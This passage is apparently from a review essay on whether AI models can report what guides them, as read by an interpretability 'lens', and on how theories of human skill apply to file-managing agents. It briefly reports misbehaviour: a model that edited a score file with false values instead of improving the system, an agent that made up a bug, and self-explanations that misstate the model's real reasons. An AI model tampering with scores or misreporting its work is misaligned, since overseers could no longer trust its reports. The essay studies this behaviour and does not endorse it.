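Another experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers did not change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and it answered 65 after a swap that turned the forties into sixties.

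This is close to Polanyi's distinction. The model relies on the length of the line to place the break while it writes, and it can name the length when asked. The length is therefore more like a clue at the edge of someone's vision, which she could attend to, than like a cyclist's balance, which he cannot describe even when asked.

A model can also be ready to say something without saying it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another experiment, researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

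Written reasoning can partly substitute for the J-space. After the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position, the model did much worse on mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. So at least some of the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer, although the cue experiments alone might cast doubt on this.

Changing what a model would say can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the task. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on a software bug search in which an agent had made up a bug. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as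 "honest" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. A team might train the folder agent in the same way to say, if interrupted, that other people's files need a backup. The agent might then check for backups when nobody interrupts it, although the experiment tested only broad principles and not a specific requirement like this one.

### Objections to the workspace account

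The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Most of the criticism concerns this comparison. Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. According to a newsletter summary of his critique, *anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also complains that the paper drops most requirements for a workspace except those that come naturally with being reportable. In commentary that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory are enthusiastic, but say that the all-or-nothing entry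 into the workspace that the theory predicts still needs a full demonstration. Four other contributors find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but want more before accepting that the set forms one unified structure. Only the weaker claim, that there is a privileged set, matters for whether an agent can report what guides it.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) tests the evidence more directly. Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. In questions that needed an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the model may not have used a separate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The experiments on poetry and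 arithmetic failed, possibly because his team made errors or because the model is weaker. He still accepts that models have an internal working memory and that the lens gives access to it, but he expects the lens to miss some things and give many false positives.

The lens has a direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, mostly single words, and it lists items without showing how they fit together. If it listed "backup", "missing" and "delete" for the folder agent, the agent might be about to delete a file because the backup is not missing, or might be holding back because the backup is missing. Chalmers raised the same problem for methods that find only concepts. No single word stands for "nobody loses work", so an agent could have that goal without the lens showing it clearly.

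### Silence, correct reports and causes

A model can represent something that it can't report. After the swap, the model labels the Spanish passage as French, but it continues in fluent Spanish and identifies a French sentence as out of place. The network still carries the information that the text is Spanish, and that information still controls the writing. The researchers created this conflict artificially, but similar conflicts occur without intervention. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic, which found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. In an unreviewed forum comment, Viswanath describes information outside the J-space of a Llama model that affected its behaviour even when the model denied that anything was there. This would be more direct evidence if other researchers confirm it.

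Conversely, a correct report doesn't show that the state behind it causes the behavior. With its internal state unaltered, the model can correctly say that the same passage is in Spanish, and the lens shows "Spanish" while the model continues the text. But changing that state doesn't change the language of the continuation, so the state behind the correct report is not the one that keeps the writing in Spanish.

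Both mistakes are easy to make with the shared folder. Suppose the agent keeps an old contract that has no backup, and when its user asks why, it answers that the file looked recent. She might conclude that the agent knows nothing about backups. Yet training may have given it a mechanism that detects missing backups and prevents deletions but doesn't affect its explanations. Researchers could test for this mechanism by changing its state and seeing whether the agent then deletes the contract.

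If the agent says it kept the contract because no backup exists, it may be right that there is no backup, and may even have checked. But it may have kept the file only because the file name contains the word "signed". A user who believes this explanation would trust the agent with other irreplaceable files and could lose the first one that has an ordinary name.

The timing of the question matters too. An agent that explains itself afterwards can read its own record, find the backup check and infer a sensible motive, as an outsider would. Asking earlier can bring information into a form that the agent can report, as it did with the length of the line, so a correct answer doesn't show that the information was in that form when the agent acted unprompted.

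The user can test the explanation without looking inside the agent, by running it on copies of the folder with small changes.

| Change to the folder | Only the missing backup stops deletion | Only "signed" stops deletion | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a backup | Deletes the contract | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Remove "signed" from the name | Keeps it | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Do both | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |

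In the last column, the agent's statement that it kept the contract because there was no backup is not simply true or false. The lack of a backup would have been enough to stop the deletion, but the agent would have kept the contract even if a backup had existed.

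## Where theories of human skill fit artificial agents and where they fail

A new employee who deletes the wrong contract is told about the mistake and is more careful next time. Theories of human skill turn facts like this into requirements for a skilled performer. An artificial agent that doesn't meet a requirement may lack something it needs to do its task well. Alternatively, the theory may be wrong, because agents or people can do well without meeting the requirement, or it may use the word "skill" for something the task doesn't call for.

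### Habit and intelligent capacity

Ryle held that in a habit "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas in a skill "one performance is modified by its predecessors". A skilled person notices and corrects her mistakes, repeats what worked and learns from other people's examples. He thought that habits come from drill and skills from training, which develops the pupil's own judgement through criticism and example.

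*Beyond automaticity* (Pacherie and Mylopoulos, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of flexibility in skilled action. A tennis player adjusts to the speed and spin of each ball (sensory sensitivity). She recognises what the positions on the court mean for her aims (situational sensitivity). Her movements follow her strategy, which she can change if her opponent defends better than she expected (strategic sensitivity).

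Artificial agents have some of this flexibility, but it depends on what changes.

| Agent | Copes with | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents | Enemies on the way | A coin that isn't at the right-hand end |
| Sokoban network | New layouts and blocked routes | Much larger boards, unless researchers strengthen some of its weights |
| GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes | Rotated and reflected mazes | A key that opens nothing |
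| Claude Opus 4.6 | Most constraints in short questions | Old recordings that an unfinished task still needs |

The CoinRun agents respond to sensory input but fail when the situation changes what they should aim for. The Sokoban network responds both to sensory input and to the situation as a whole, since it drops a route that turns out to be blocked. But it can't adopt a different purpose, because its purpose is fixed in its weights.

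Few of these agents learn from their own performance after training ends. The Sokoban network plays its thousandth level with the same weights as its first. The agents trained on slot machines adjust their choices after each result, but only within an episode. Likewise, a folder agent that starts every task afresh will repeat a mistake its user corrected the day before, unless it receives a record of the correction.

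Even with a record of earlier work, an agent may not correct the mistakes in it. The trading agents that took over from a weaker agent often continued its drift away from the original goal. The weaker agent's performance did affect theirs, but a skilled person would have noticed the mistake and corrected it. This is a shortcoming in an agent that works repeatedly for the same team.

Ryle's theory also has problems, because drill doesn't have to lead to rigid behaviour, at least for networks. Reinforcement learning resembles drill, since an algorithm adjusts the agent according to a number, without criticism or example. Yet it produced a network that plans routes through levels it has never seen.

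Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, objects to Ryle's division between skills and habits. People call an action automatic to explain either how someone succeeds without paying attention or why an action went wrong. Hertzberg argues that Ryle runs these two uses together, and that his division dissolves once they are separated. In CoinRun, for example, running to the right succeeded in training and failed in testing, although nothing inside the agent had changed. Calling this behavior a habit only after it fails describes the result, not the mechanism. It is more useful to say which changes an agent can cope with.

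Pacherie and Mylopoulos add that skilled people strive to improve. They cite a study of athletes at the Olympics and world championships, in which the medallists tended to care about both mastering their sport and results, while the others tended to focus only on results. An agent can clear a folder well without this ambition. If a theory of skill requires it, the agent fails to qualify only because of how the theory defines "skill".

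### A body and something at stake

According to Gehrman and Schwenkler's *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Dreyfus argued in the 1970s and 1980s that computers can't be intelligent because they lack bodies. In his relevance argument, he had concluded that a program can't find the facts that matter just by reasoning from other stored facts. He thought people find them through their bodies and their concerns.

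White explains the role of the body with Dreyfus's example of dribbling a basketball. The player responds to the bounce of the floor and the friction of the ball on her skin, which even the best mime can't recreate without a ball. A person's concerns also affect what she notices. Someone about to chop onions sees a knife on the counter as a tool for chopping, while someone tidying the kitchen sees it as a thing to put away. A computer has no body and nothing matters to it, so on Dreyfus's view no part of a situation stands out to it as something to respond to.

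Unlike the mime, the folder agent gets some feedback when it acts. A command may return an error message because a file is in use, or a shorter listing because the deletion worked. But agents can lack other kinds of feedback. In a task where two colleagues shared a pair of earbuds, for example, most models left the sound off-centre. A person wearing the left earbud would have noticed at once that the sound was too quiet, but the agents had to think of checking the setting. Not having a body made this task harder, though a sensor that reported the sound level in each earbud would have solved the problem as well as hearing it.

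Concern is more complicated because it can mean either that an agent registers what matters or that something matters to the agent itself. Those who think learned sensitivity is enough can say that a network learns to register what matters from people who do care, because people's concerns influence what they write and reward. Training can therefore lead an agent to notice a missing backup even when it has no stake in the outcome.

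The paired questions from *The Model Says Walk* support this reply. Claude Opus 4.6 has never lifted anything, but it did almost as well as the human raters, even though some questions depended on what a person can carry. It struggled more in the iPhone scenarios, where it had to look for what mattered. Dreyfus could answer that people look out of concern, since someone who dreads losing her interviews will check before she deletes anything. But rewarding an agent for checking might have the same effect, so these failures don't show that it needs to care.

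Giving an agent its own needs wouldn't necessarily help either. The ForageWorld agents had needs and learned to look after themselves, but a folder agent with needs would protect a colleague's draft only if those needs depended on the draft. Similarly, people who care a lot about their own work can still be careless with other people's.

Robots trained end to end, in which one network turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands, can meet the requirement of a body. A robot that dribbles a real ball, for example, has to deal with its bounce and friction. But a robot with wheels and a gripper might not generalise as people do, because its body isn't human. It also need not have anything at stake, since breaking a glass affects its training only if someone has set up the training to take breakage into account.

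Such a robot's success also wouldn't prove that skill needs no represented goal. The robot might have learned to plan, as the Sokoban network did, and researchers would have to look inside the robot's network to find out.

Gehrman and Schwenkler think Dreyfus mainly wanted to offer an account of human action at least as plausible as the traditional one. That is more modest than claiming that nothing without a body could be intelligent, which looks wrong for tasks that consist of text and files. Someone could still reserve the word "skill" for performers who care how things turn out, but that definition wouldn't help a user predict which files her agent will delete.

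### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but happen not to have stated. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community.

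Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate the relational kind with an early type of laser. Scientists who built it from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its way of mounting the capacitor, upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short enough to have the low inductance the laser needed. Builders could follow the practice without understanding inductance, and people only later described the difference in those terms.

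Collins and Thorne's main argument is that scientists rely on collective knowledge to judge which papers to take seriously, and that they learn it mostly through conversation in small, closed groups of experts. Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them called it professionally done, but they all decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised the paper as a typical attack on relativity, a line of criticism whose time had passed. Language models learn mainly from written text, so they can't reach this kind of knowledge while it is forming. Counting how often an idea appears in the literature is a poor substitute, because good new ideas are also rare at first.

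Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models in April 2025 with a variation on a well-known puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, one of which contains a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, so staying wins a goat with probability 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, although several mentioned the apocalypse. By contrast, all ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. (They excluded four other people, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution.)

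This result is weak evidence about spoken expertise. People outside a closed group also know that survivors can eat a goat, and the idea was surely in the models' training text. The models more likely failed to identify it as relevant. The test also used only one question and models that are now old. Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass once people have discussed the puzzle, so a later success would hardly count against their view. New, unpublished puzzles would be a fairer test, especially in pairs where the survivors need food in one version and transport in the other.

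The best reply to their main argument starts from their concession that a language model could conceivably learn to understand gravitational-wave physics from practitioners' conversations, as Collins did by spending 45 years among them. They think the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins does, and would need structured exposure to the community. They also worry that developers couldn't control what models learned from large amounts of speech. These obstacles are serious, but they concern access and control, and don't imply that a language model could never acquire such knowledge.

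Some of the knowledge experts rely on also reaches the written record. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) compared answers about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a basic quantity in physics. Standard ChatGPT agreed with experts in the field, while versions that the researchers had set up to prioritise selected fringe papers did not. The standard model had therefore learned from the written record much of what it needed to answer as an expert would. But the modified models followed the fringe papers, which the experts could set aside.

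Models can also recover knowledge that experts find hard to state. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares GPT-4o's responses to students' mistakes under different kinds of guidance. A language model wrote the guidance in three conditions, and in two of them the responses were significantly better than the expert tutors' own. Guidance that a model drew from recorded tutoring conversations, with no fixed format, also worked better than a framework that researchers built from interviews with experts. Recorded conversations can thus convey some of what experts leave out when they explain themselves. But tutoring is a well-established practice, so this is weaker evidence about the frontier of a science. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) examines the contested literature on high-temperature superconductors and concludes that models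 can organise conflicting evidence but shouldn't replace expert judgement.

Collins's division helps to explain what the folder agent is missing:

- **Relational:** the team keeps its raw data next to an analysis script because the script looks for it there. Nobody has written this down, and some of the team may not know the reason. One sentence in the request would be enough to prevent the mistake.
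- **Somatic:** there is hardly anything of this kind in the task. The agent deletes files with commands, so it doesn't need a trained hand.
- **Collective:** the team has a shared sense of which drafts anyone may delete and when a question would seem fussy or rude. This changes with the people and the occasion, so no short list of rules would capture it.

Collins and Thorne make a related distinction between actions that people can repeat the same way everywhere, such as a salute, and actions that must change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Deleting temporary files is closer to a salute, while messaging a colleague about her unfinished draft is closer to a greeting.

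Like an agent, a new employee lacks the team's relational and collective knowledge on her first day, which makes her uninformed but not necessarily unskilled. An agent is at fault if it could have found the missing information but didn't, like the agents that archived documents without checking for a legal review. The employee becomes a member of the team over time, whereas an agent that starts every task afresh does not. Transcripts of the team's meetings might help the agent, but people would still leave much unsaid in them.

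Budding's conclusion that language models may have tacit knowledge is consistent with this, because she uses the term in Davies's sense, while Collins studies how people come to share knowledge.

### Meshed control

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, reject the view that experts perform largely automatically. In their account, called meshed control, automatic processes take over much of the execution as a person learns, but cognitive control remains important. Cognitive control includes directing attention, keeping information in mind, switching between goals and stopping a wrong response. It deals mostly with strategy and does more as the task gets harder.

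*Meshed Architecture of Performance as a Model of Situated Cognition* (Gallagher and Varga, 2020) discusses a cricket batter facing a ball travelling at 140 km/h. One elite cricketer says batters have to be "mindless", but a good batter also sends the ball where the state of the game requires, which a fixed reflex couldn't do.

*Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (Christensen and Bicknell, 2022) describes how Christensen, who had ridden mountain bikes for several years with a beginner's technique, coped with a new technique and a new bike. He changed his strategies as he rode and sometimes abandoned them partway through. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one rider who was also one of the researchers. It is still instructive that Christensen understood an important technique in theory and thought he was using it, until Bicknell, his instructor, saw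 that he wasn't.

Language-model agents that reason before they act look similar in some ways. The written reasoning might work out which files are at risk, and the network then produces the necessary commands fluently. These agents can also make the rider's mistake by writing that they will check the backups and then never doing so.

One difference between people and agents is when they can change an action. A tennis player can start an attacking shot and turn it into a drop shot at the last moment. Pacherie and Mylopoulos argue that she can do this because she represents the stroke as a hierarchy of parts and can replace the last ones. An agent typically reasons, issues a command and waits for the result. If one command deletes 300 files, the agent can't reconsider partway through. If it deletes them one at a time, it can reconsider after each file, but the job takes longer. This limitation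 comes partly from how people set up the agent, so they can reduce it without changing the network.

An agent also has no clear boundary between control and automatic execution. The same weights produce the reasoning and the commands, and the reasoning may leave out what determined the agent's choice. The Sokoban network plans without writing anything, so fluent execution can itself involve planning. In people, practice also frees up limited attention. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether the task is familiar or new, so practice doesn't free up its attention in the same way. The theory's description of people doesn't transfer well to agents on these points, but that doesn't make an agent worse at its task.

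Other differences do affect performance. On the meshed account, control includes situation awareness: noticing what is relevant, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Agents often lacked this awareness in the iPhone scenarios, and more time to reason hardly helped. Control also includes suppressing a biased response, which the chess network failed to do in the forgotten puzzles. It found the right move but didn't suppress its bias toward a quieter one.

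Agents may also help settle a disagreement among supporters of such accounts. Christensen and colleagues hold that strategic control doesn't become strongly automatic. Pacherie and Mylopoulos think it can, and give the example of an experienced journalist. She follows leads and interviews sources as a matter of routine, but has to plan each interview because questions that suit a pop star may not suit the Pope. The agents that deleted all four expired recordings may have worked the same way, with a habit of finding whatever was past its date and deleting it, though the steps they took to do so could be flexible. If so, they didn't consider whether that routine suited the task, which was the decision that most needed attention.

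Much of the research on meshed control concerns fast physical actions that leave no time to deliberate. Clearing a folder is rarely urgent, so an agent that deliberates before every deletion might be the best assistant for the job, even though it would be unskilled if only fluent performance under time pressure counted as skill.

Researchers could test whether an agent's control continues during execution by changing the situation partway through a task. For example, they could let it delete two of the four recordings, then add a notice to the output of its most recent command saying that an unfinished task now needs the third. If the agent stops to reconsider, its control continues during execution, but if it keeps following its original list, it did its reasoning in advance and then stopped checking for changes.
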